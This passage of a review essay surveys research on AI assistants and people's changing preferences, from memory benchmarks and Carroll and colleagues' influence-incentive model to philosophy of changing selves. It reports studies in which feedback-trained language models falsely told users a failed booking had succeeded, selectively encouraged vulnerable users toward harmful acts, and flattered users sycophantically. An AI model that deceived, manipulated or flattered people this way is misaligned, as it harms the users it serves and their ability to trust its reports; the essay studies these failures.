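Notes also help only if the model writing them detects the change. In HorizonBench, the two newer models scored lower when they answered from their own notes than when they read the relevant conversations directly. GPT-6 Astra fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon from 58.0% to 42.0%, although both were instructed to record changed preferences. A keyword search for the ten most relevant turns also did poorly, finding the life-event conversation slightly less often than random selection would have. A conversation about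 becoming a chief executive, for example, needn't mention Socratic discussion.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that act on users' preferences when ordering deliveries, choosing local businesses and booking travel. Its 56 simulated users have over 2,000 preferences in total, which appear, disappear or change between tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of tasks with the full history, 45.4% with a memory it managed itself, and 43.0% with similarity search. Some weaker models did better with a memory than with the full history. This may be because they have trouble using a long record, whereas stronger models lose more from what a short one omits.

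### Remembering, updating and acting

When a person's preference changes, an assistant has to remember what they said, recognise what no longer holds, and act on the updated preference. It can do one of these and still fail at the next.

Models do fairly well at updating a record when a conversation contains the change. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,500 real chatbot conversations and asked models to revise a stored profile after a new conversation. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human-checked profile. Two human annotators matched each other at 0.84, so there was little room for improvement. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it had helped write the test material. HorizonBench is harder because the model must infer the new preference from an event.

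Agents can also struggle to act on preferences they have been told. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the user's true preferences, so that they had nothing to remember or update, the DeepSeek models still scored only 52.7% and the Claude models 51.2%. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, where agents had to infer the preferences from past interactions, most of the DeepSeek models' errors came from failing to infer or use a preference, not from mistakes with the tools. The agents often picked a popular or highly rated option instead of the one that suited the user.

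Better memory can also make an assistant act on the wrong information. In AlpsBench, one memory system raised a model's success at using facts about the user from 41% to 72%, but every memory system made the same model worse at keeping role-play apart from real life. An assistant helping a middle-aged professional write a CV might include details from a game in which the user played a student.

These tests rely heavily on simulated users, who are in some ways easier to track than real people. A simulated preference has one correct value at every moment, and the generator records exactly when it changed. A real person who is gradually losing patience with taxi rides may have no exact moment of change, and may give different answers depending on how the agent asks. A benchmark that requires one right answer can't represent such a preference.

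Simulated users can also be harder to serve than real ones. The chief executive in HorizonBench asks her question once and the test ends. A real user who received a Socratic answer might reply that she just wants the framework, giving the assistant evidence of her current preference. In a separate test with live tools, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss in score disappeared when the simulated user restated the final request at the end. How much these failures matter in practice therefore depends on how often people repeat or correct themselves, which the benchmarks don't measure.

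In HorizonBench, the generator also sets how the user's preferences will change, and the tested model's replies can't affect those preferences. A real executive who talks to a Socratic assistant every day for six months might come to like being questioned, or lose patience with it sooner than she otherwise would have.

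## When the system changes what people want

If the chief executive comes to like Socratic questions because her assistant keeps asking them, the assistant is following a current preference that it helped create.

Influence is the difference a system makes to how a person's preferences develop, compared with doing nothing. Much of it is harmless, but it becomes a problem for alignment when training rewards a system for changing people in ways they wouldn't want.

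### A model in which the reward can change

Carroll and colleagues study influence with a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning. A system takes actions that change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores them. A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- A, the system's possible actions.
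- Θ, the possible mental states of the person.
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each mental state θ.
- T, a rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next mental state, given the current ones and the system's action.

In an assistance game, θ stays fixed, but here it can change in response to what the system does. θ covers anything that affects how the person rates an action, so it includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

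Under this definition, a system's policy influences a person if it makes any sequence of the person's mental states more or less likely than it would be if the system always did nothing. A training objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

By this definition, a system can influence someone by keeping them the same. If the executive would have come to prefer direct frameworks but her daily conversations with the assistant prevent it, the assistant has influenced her even though her preference never changed. A system can also have an influence incentive without intending to change people, because the incentive depends only on which policies score best.

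### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. Bob originally rates the content at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0.

Now suppose training adds up Bob's ratings as they come in. A system that shows him the content at each of n steps scores:

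−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

If the system changes Bob, it loses 100 points with one step. With two steps it scores 0, the same as if it had left him alone, so it has no incentive to influence him. With three steps it scores 100 and with ten it scores 800, and the best policy is then always to change him. The original Bob would have rated those ten exposures at −1,000 in total, but he gives only the first rating.

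Adding up ratings this way is a problem when the system can change the person giving them, even though the method sounds fair because the person living through each moment seems the best judge of it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning effectively use this objective, since their reward usually comes from clicks and other engagement at the time.

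### Longer and shorter horizons

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible mental states, predictable effects, and a change that nobody can undo. They prove that adding up ratings creates an influence incentive over a long enough horizon if the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it.

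This is because the system gives up reward only while it is changing the person, then benefits from the change at every later step. Suppose Alice's assistant earns 6 points a day by helping her eat well. It could instead spend 30 days soothing her worries about her health, earning only 4 points a day, and then earn 7 points a day once she is content. The assistant loses 60 points in the first 30 days and needs another 60 days to make them up. Over any horizon longer than 90 days, it earns more by changing Alice. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the calculation is similar.

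The theorem doesn't show that the change is bad. If Alice could learn to love vegetables and would then rate her meals more highly, a long horizon would favour that too.

A developer might therefore train systems to consider only the next step. This would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline scores 3 and an honest one scores 2, but after one misleading headline the user trusts the site less and rates everything at 1. A system that looks one step ahead picks the misleading headline. Over three steps, honest headlines score a total of 6, while starting with a misleading one scores a total of 5. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

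A longer horizon gives the system more time to change people and benefit from the change, but it also lets training account for harm that appears later. A short horizon also prevents a system from learning to teach a difficult subject if the teaching takes longer than the horizon.

### The trouble with "doing nothing"

The definition of influence needs a baseline, and it is often unclear what that should be. For a video site, doing nothing could mean showing a blank page, the newest videos or a random selection. For a chatbot asked for advice, it could mean staying silent, but the person might then ask a friend or another chatbot. Each alternative would affect the person differently, so the same conversation could count as a large or small influence depending on the baseline.

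*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses random recommendations as an approximate baseline. This makes the calculation possible, but random videos can also change people's tastes.

The baseline isn't necessarily good for the person either. Without the system, Bob might have picked up conspiracy theories from his friends. A system that steered him away from those theories would be influencing him, and he might be grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define.

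In an experiment, the comparison group supplies the baseline:

Estimated influence = change in the group that used the AI − change in the comparison group

The estimate is limited by the choice of comparison group. If the second group also used AI, for example, the estimate doesn't show how people would have developed without it.

### Simulated people

The 2022 paper simulated people whose tastes changed according to a rule from earlier research. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed their preferences towards a single point. One that considered only the next choice did the same, but less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

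The researchers also trained a model on past choices to predict how a new recommender would change people. The model did almost as well as a method that knew the true rule for these changes. This suggests a company could check for influence before releasing a system, though real people may not follow any rule so neatly. The researchers note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice.

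Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the model reported it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by mentioning the weather.

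In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users even when they were only 2% of all users. It recognised them from background information suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it treated the other users normally. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model often scored no worse than before. Using other models to filter out bad conversations during training helped in some cases but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

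Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real feedback would do so. It also provides limited evidence about changing preferences, because the therapist's users already wanted to do something harmful. A third task comes closer to showing such a change. Users were undecided about a harmful act, and the model learned to leave out the act's drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. But Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because the users always enjoyed the result.

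A later test used a newer model and a more typical training signal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 prompts to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgment, for instance by deciding a moral question for them. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for answers the preference model favoured did not substantially raise or lower the share that took over the user's judgment, whereas the simulated thumbs-up ratings had pushed the earlier model towards such answers.

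### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to RLHF. In support of this, an analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But one study also found sycophancy in models before RLHF, though another researcher couldn't reproduce this with OpenAI's models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined both the written answers that models first learn to imitate and the comparisons they learn from afterwards. Both sets of data leaned towards sycophancy, so removing the comparisons probably wouldn't solve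 the problem.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that a model can influence people by agreeing with them. In one experiment, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model rated themselves about 2.1 points more in the right than people who used a less agreeable one, and about 1.4 points less likely to try to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more. The conversations changed their judgment of a particular conflict, which is different from changing how much they value their relationships in general.

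### Real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations, so nobody had to read users' messages. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time.

Researchers distinguished three ways a conversation could mislead someone: by distorting their beliefs, by leading them to judgments that don't reflect their values, or by leading them to act against their values. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. For example, a user who repeatedly asks whether they are a good person, and accepts the answer, is letting the model make a value judgment for them, even though they may have reached the same answer alone.

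Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. Typically, users asked the model to confirm a suspicion, it did so emphatically, and they built on the answer. The model rarely invented false claims.

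The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. For example, some users sent messages the model had written for them and later said the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers found no case of distorted value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations, but they could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed might not feel any.

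Approval ratings don't reliably reveal these problems. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their values, probably because many noticed and regretted it.

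These figures don't measure influence, because there is no comparison group. Someone who left a conversation convinced that their family was spying on them may have been just as convinced when it began. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so they don't show whether users would have preferred a more cautious answer.

### Experiments on opinions, values and attachment

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as promoting an incompetent relative. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

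When the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other acts barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the difference in purpose.

The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but unusually high or low ratings tend to move in those directions when people answer again, even without any persuasion. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle on average, where such movements would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out this explanation.

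The experiment mainly measured opinions about particular acts, despite the paper's title. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed much less consistently than those opinions. If participants had come to care less about fairness in general, one might expect those ratings to fall too.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly and didn't instruct the AI to persuade anyone. Their 200 participants wrote advice for people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers prompted the models to support the person's thinking without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed summary written by AI.

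After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers subtracted the average for social values, such as caring for others and respecting tradition, from the average for personal ones, such as success and independence. Compared with the group that read the summary, the groups that talked to a model shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and power. After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

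The conversation took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may come from the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma. The effect also faded quickly, which suggests that the models affected which values were on people's minds, not what they valued in the long run. That could still matter to someone who makes an important decision right after the conversation.

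Research on attachment to AI has lasted longer. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which people shared an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to the stranger. This may be partly because people discovered what talking to the AI was like, as they rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected.

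The researchers also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT every day about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Before and after, 981 people said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues:

| Assigned subject | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
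| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Compared with the impersonal group, a month of personal conversations raised the preference for AI by 12.8 percentage points (11.6 − (−1.2)). Daily use alone therefore doesn't explain the shift. But every group used ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. The analysis also included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to drop out of the personal group, the true effect would be smaller.

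The trial recorded whom people said they would talk to, but not whom they actually talked to. It is good evidence that a system can change how much people prefer the system itself. Companies that profit from engagement have the most reason to welcome this kind of change. The trial doesn't show that people came to value friendship less.

### Don't teachers do the same?

Teachers and advisers regularly change what people want, often on purpose. Kanwal and Tran trace this idea of moral education back to Aristotle, and note that public health campaigns treat the desire to smoke as something to change. A tutor or therapist with no influence, human or AI, would be useless, and if influence itself were wrong, an assistant would have to do nothing to be acceptable.

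This is a good reason not to treat all influence as harmful, but it doesn't remove the worry about incentives. A teacher paid only according to the total of their pupils' daily ratings could earn more by getting the class to love easy lessons. Most teachers are also judged on exam results and by parents, and have their own idea of a good education. A system trained only on ratings has no such checks, so it will favour whichever change in what a person wants raises the ratings most, whether or not it is good for them.

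We also can't tell from the numbers in Bob's case whether a change is good. Suppose the system sets him piano practice instead of showing him conspiracy content. He hates the first session, then comes to love playing, and loses interest again if he stops. The ratings could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy case, yet many people would welcome this influence. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that a new story can make the same mathematical case look desirable.

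Manipulation differs from other influence in how it changes people. It gets around their judgment, for example by deceiving them, hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness. The model that lied about bookings was manipulating its users. Teng and colleagues' chatbot hid its purpose, even if some of its arguments were good. The models in Rahman and colleagues' study influenced people without being instructed to.

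AI can also influence people through open argument. Teng and colleagues cite research in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the opposite of what happened to Bob. If the arguments were honest and the evidence accurate, this was closer to teaching than manipulation.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. The user often asks for agreement and gets it, with no hidden plan on either side. But if the model agrees because training rewarded it for pleasing people, its agreement is poor evidence that the user is right, and the user may not realise this.

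### How to tell whether values have changed

Values are lasting, general standards, so a different answer at the end of a conversation isn't enough to show that someone's values have changed. To test whether an assistant makes people care more about personal success, researchers could randomly assign some people to use it for a year and others to carry on as usual. They would measure both groups' values at the start and end of the year, and again some months after the first group stopped using it.

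If the difference disappears when people stop using the assistant, it may have been a mood or a passing change in what was on their minds. If it appears only on subjects they discussed with the assistant, that suggests their opinions changed. If the difference goes away once they learn that something the assistant told them was false, the change was in their beliefs.

A change in a person's values should also show up in decisions they never discussed with the assistant, especially ones that require a sacrifice, such as giving up evenings with friends to work. They should judge themselves differently too. For example, someone who used to be proud of turning down a promotion for their family might come to see it as a mistake.

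None of the studies above meets this standard, although lasting shifts seem possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise whose effect on people's reported values was still detectable four weeks later. Such exercises deliberately target values, whereas everyday use of an assistant might have a smaller effect.

Detecting a small effect would require a large study. By a standard rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of d standard deviations, each group needs about 16/d² people. For a shift of 0.1, that is 1,600 people per group. If a system changed only the most vulnerable 2% of its users, by a full standard deviation, the average would shift by 0.02, and each group would need 40,000 people. A system that pushed different users in opposite directions might not shift the average at all.

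## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Even after we measure how an assistant has changed Alice, we still have to decide whether to judge its help by what she wanted when she gave her instruction or by what she wants later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either rewards an AI system for influencing people in ways they may not want or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. Their analysis assumes full knowledge of a person's preferences and how they change, so inferring preferences more accurately wouldn't remove the problem.

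### Six answers for Alice

Suppose the assistant can follow one of three plans for the coming year. The table shows made-up daily scores for each plan, first from Alice when she gave the instruction, then from the contented Alice she will become only if the assistant soothes her worries.

| Plan | Early Alice | Contented Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage healthy eating | 6 | −1 |
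| Soothe her and order fast food | −10 | 7 |

In the formulas below, r(t, θ) is the score that Alice in mental state θ gives to what happens on day t. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ on day t, and θ_H at the end. The system maximises the expected sum of the scores over all days.

| Preference that counts | Score for each day | Best plan for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary | r(t, θₜ) | Soothe, given enough time |
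| Initial | r(t, θ₀) | Encourage |
| Final | r(t, θ_H) | Soothe |
| Undisturbed | Average of r(t, θ) over the states she might have been in without the system | Encourage, unless she would probably have changed anyway |
| Privileged | r(t, θ*), where θ* is the "correct" state | Depends on the choice of θ* |
| Every possible self | No single score: each self must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Do nothing |

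Comparing the scores this way assumes that a point means the same to both Alices, which philosophers dispute. If the scores come from asking people, each self also has a reason to exaggerate.

The weakness of relying on a person's momentary preferences is that a system can gain by changing the person who judges it, as in the earlier example of Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

Judging by the initial preference respects what Alice asked for. It also seems to remove the system's incentive to change her, because her later opinions don't affect the score. However, it gives the system an incentive to keep people as they are. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what Charlie approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking Charlie again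 later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept his opinion from changing.

The initial preference can also favour a life that the person would hate. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he became a poet, he would dislike it and rate each day at −10. But before trying it, Derek rates the life highly, so according to his initial preference the assistant should get him writing and never let him stop. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the would-be poet simply loses interest.

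Judging by a person's final preferences benefits from hindsight, since people often learn what matters to them as they go. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, where annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. But the system only needs the person to approve at the end, so it would convert Bob even if it had just one step in which to act.

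In the model, Derek's ambition returns when he stops writing, so the plan that best satisfies his final preference is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. He would then approve of the years he spent writing, even though he hated them at the time.

The undisturbed preference is the one Alice would have had if the system had done nothing. This standard allows for natural changes of mind, and the system can't raise its score by changing her. Suppose there is a probability p that by a given day she would have come to prefer fast food anyway. The two active plans then score:

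- Encouraging: 6(1 − p) − p = 6 − 7p
- Ordering: −10(1 − p) + 7p = −10 + 17p

The assistant should encourage her if p is below 2/3 and order the burger if p is above it. But nobody can observe p once the assistant has acted. The standard also gives no credit for growth that a person could achieve only with help, and it doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence. Without the system, Derek would keep his ambition and never act on it, so this standard also favours pushing him into the life he would hate. A stricter version forbids the system to alter the course of a person's preferences at all. Under that version, doing nothing is the only optimal plan in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider.

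If one self's standard is correct, it should obviously be used throughout, but somebody has to identify which one it is. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Perhaps the energetic Diana is the better judge, or perhaps the trainer should leave a tired person alone. Diana's scores have the same structure as Bob's, and as with his piano practice, the scores alone aren't enough to determine whose standard is correct.

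### Only what every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that avoids choosing between selves. A plan is unambiguously desirable if, for every mental state θ that the person could reach:

Expected total score of the plan, judged by θ ≥ expected total score of doing nothing, judged by θ

Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another. The system may influence the person, but no version of them will rate the result below what would have happened without it.

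In Alice's case, encouragement fails because contented Alice gives it −1, and ordering fails because early Alice gives it −10, which leaves only doing nothing. This will happen often, because any self can veto a plan, and selves who disagree will tend to veto what the others want. Tired Diana, for example, rules out a trainer that ever nudges her.

Even selves who would exist only if the system misbehaved get a veto. For example, contented Alice would exist only if the assistant soothed Alice, yet her opinion prevents the assistant from encouraging early Alice to eat well.

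Some plans do pass. If the assistant found a healthy lunch that tasted as good as a burger, early Alice might give it 3 and contented Alice 1. It makes sense to look for such plans first, but often there won't be one. When there isn't, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to build the system at all.

### Desires a person no longer has

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about what people have reason to do for themselves. Parfit separates two kinds of desire. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants this only if they still feel like it then. But someone who spends fifty years working to save Venice, and paying into a fund for it, may want the city saved even if they later stop caring. The question is whether they still have a reason to pay if a new passion takes over and they do stop caring.

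Parfit gives a similar example. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted to become a poet more than anything, whether or not he would want it later. He then lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. If it makes no difference when a person has a desire, he still had a strong reason to write poems after he stopped wanting to, which most people would find hard to believe.

Parfit argues against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all the desires of their life. Its defenders could exclude past desires because people no longer have them, but they would then have to explain why future desires, which people don't have yet, should count as much as present ones. When a desire rests on a value, he thinks people should give priority to the values they now accept. They can ignore an old desire if they have rejected the value behind it, unless they regard their change of mind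 as a corruption.

Alice meant her instruction to hold even if she later wanted something else, but for Parfit, that alone wouldn't give her a reason to keep it. She can set the instruction aside if she has decided that enjoying her meals matters more than her health, but if she is only hungry, she hasn't changed her mind about what matters.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that past selves' preferences can deserve some weight because of their sacrifices. In his example, Blandine gave up time with her friends to practise music and to study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Her values then changed, and she now wants to study physics at a university that accepted her because of that earlier work. Pettigrew compares her to a woman whose late grandmother made sacrifices for her education. Blandine could reasonably give some weight to her own earlier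 wishes, just as the woman could to her grandmother's wish that she go to university.

A defender of Parfit could reply that the grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew answers that a person is like a group made up of successive selves, and the earlier Blandine never gave up her wish either. This answer is convincing only to someone who accepts that picture of a person. Others have also tried to give the past some weight. *Prudence and past selves* (2017) argues that we can benefit our past selves, and Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about.

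### The life a person actually leads

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. They will regret either choice, so regret can't guide them. Bykvist argues that only how a person feels about a life while leading it counts. The person should therefore compare how they would feel about marriage while married with how they would feel about single life while single.

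This gives the right advice about Derek, who would hate being a poet. But on a simple reading it favours soothing Alice, because contented Alice rates her life at 7 and healthy Alice rates hers at 6. A defender could reply that the theory is about prudence, meaning what is good for Alice, and that there are other reasons not to manipulate people, even into a life they like. That seems fair, but anyone using the theory to judge an assistant would have to add those reasons.

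### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want:

Value of an outcome = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

U₁ to Uₙ are the scores that the person's selves in that outcome would give it, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. In one example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Her past and present selves give conservation work 6 and police work 2. If she joins the police, her values will adapt to the job, and her future self will give it 18. If that self has weight w, police work scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, which is more than 6 if w is above 1/4.

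The same method protects Alice fairly well. If contented Alice has weight w, soothing scores −10(1 − w) + 7w. Encouragement scores 6 whatever w is, because her preferences don't change under that plan. Soothing wins only if w is above 16/17, or about 94%, so even a small weight on early Alice's preferences would prevent it.

The result depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's present memories and values, or whose sacrifices one has benefited from. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this gives people little guidance. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, knowing that he will later want the money for something else. Pettigrew thinks he should commit it, because his present values are closer to him. Burri imagines Fernanda,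 who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later want to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits, though her later values seem better.

A rule could give morally better values more weight, but the moral judgment would then determine the result. Pettigrew accepts that rationality puts few limits on the weights and offers only considerations for choosing them, and Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. This may be enough for someone choosing for herself, but an assistant that set Alice's weights would be making the judgment that she was supposed to make.

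### Wanting to want something

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed people's desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt thought that an addict who takes the drug despite this second desire is moved by a force other than their own will.

Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. An assistant that simply matched his preferences would fill his evenings with serious films and make it harder for him to become the person he wants to be.

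If Alice craves a burger but wishes she didn't, Frankfurt's view gives the assistant a reason to keep to her instruction. But if she is happy to want the burger, there is no conflict between her desires to resolve.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire. If it needs a higher desire to give it authority, the series never ends. Frankfurt replied that the series ends when a person commits to a desire decisively, leaving no further question about where they stand. That may stop the series, but the soothed Alice could be just as committed as someone who had changed on her own.

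Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about being influenced. They suggest letting people's reward functions score changes from one mental state to another. Early Alice could then give a low score to being soothed, separately from her scores for the meals.

### What a better-informed self would want

Ideal-adviser theories say that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, applies a similar idea to AI. A system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky meant it for humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to individuals, where it offers a candidate for the privileged preference, θ*.

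Alice's ideal adviser would know how dangerous fast food is for her, how much she enjoys it, and what the assistant did to change her mind. If she changed her mind because the assistant hid a risk, the adviser wouldn't share her new preference.

The main objection is that nobody can ask this adviser. People can't reach the required state of mind, and Carroll and colleagues see no scalable way to calculate what someone in it would want. A defender can reply that the ideal is useful even if nobody reaches it. Giving Alice accurate information and time to think brings her a little closer, and the assistant doesn't have to guess where she would end up. This helps when the two Alices disagree about facts, but it may not if both know the facts and still weigh health and pleasure differently. Carroll and colleagues doubt that every person has a single true reward function.

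### Tying oneself to the mast

Early Alice tried to settle the matter in advance, as Ulysses does in the *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to untie him even if he begs. When he hears the song and begs, they tighten the ropes. They are right to do so, because he foresaw this request, he knew what would cause it, and once the ship has passed he will be glad they kept him tied.

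Alice's instruction works the same way if she asks for a burger because she is hungry. Holding someone to an earlier decision is harder to justify when their change in preference lasts. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse because, in an ethically important sense, the older man isn't the person she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it.

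But this argument would equally support a selfish young man who wanted to stop his older self from becoming generous. Many people who agree about the nobleman may do so because they share his politics. One could accept the argument in both cases, on the grounds that a promise is binding whatever its content, but then people could bind their older selves to almost anything.

Whether a new preference should count can depend on whether the person's values have changed or something is temporarily overpowering them. Pettigrew compares two lifelong atheists who ask for a priest as they are dying. Bill asks because he is terrified, and Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his atheist values but fear is driving his choice. Brenda converted on a trip to Rome after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she expected to live many more years. She was fatally injured on the way home, and her request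 for a priest reflects what she now values.

The assistant can look for the same difference in Alice. If she asks for a burger just before lunch and is relieved in the evening that she didn't get one, her instruction worked as she intended. If she withdraws the instruction after breakfast, and says the same a week later, she has probably changed her mind. Refusing her would then mean enforcing a wish she no longer holds.

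### How the change came about

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the researcher Nora Ammann proposes looking at how a change in values happened. Ammann argues that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that serves only a person's initial preference has a reason to prevent legitimate changes, and one that serves only their final preference has a reason to cause illegitimate ones.

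Ammann thinks much depends on how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. The student who takes classes to learn to love opera can quit at any time, while someone whose cult drugged them into loving it could not, though they may end up with the same taste. Similarly, if Diana chose her trainer for its nudges and can turn them off, she has a degree of control over the change that Bob lacks.

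But people accept many changes they didn't direct. Illness can alter what someone cares about, and children have little control over their upbringing. Illness isn't anyone's action, so arguably nobody has to justify it. Parents do act on their children, though, and an account of legitimacy has to explain when they may. Ammann presents self-direction as a starting point, and it is more useful for clear cases than for borderline ones, such as a recommender system that gradually gets someone interested in a new hobby.

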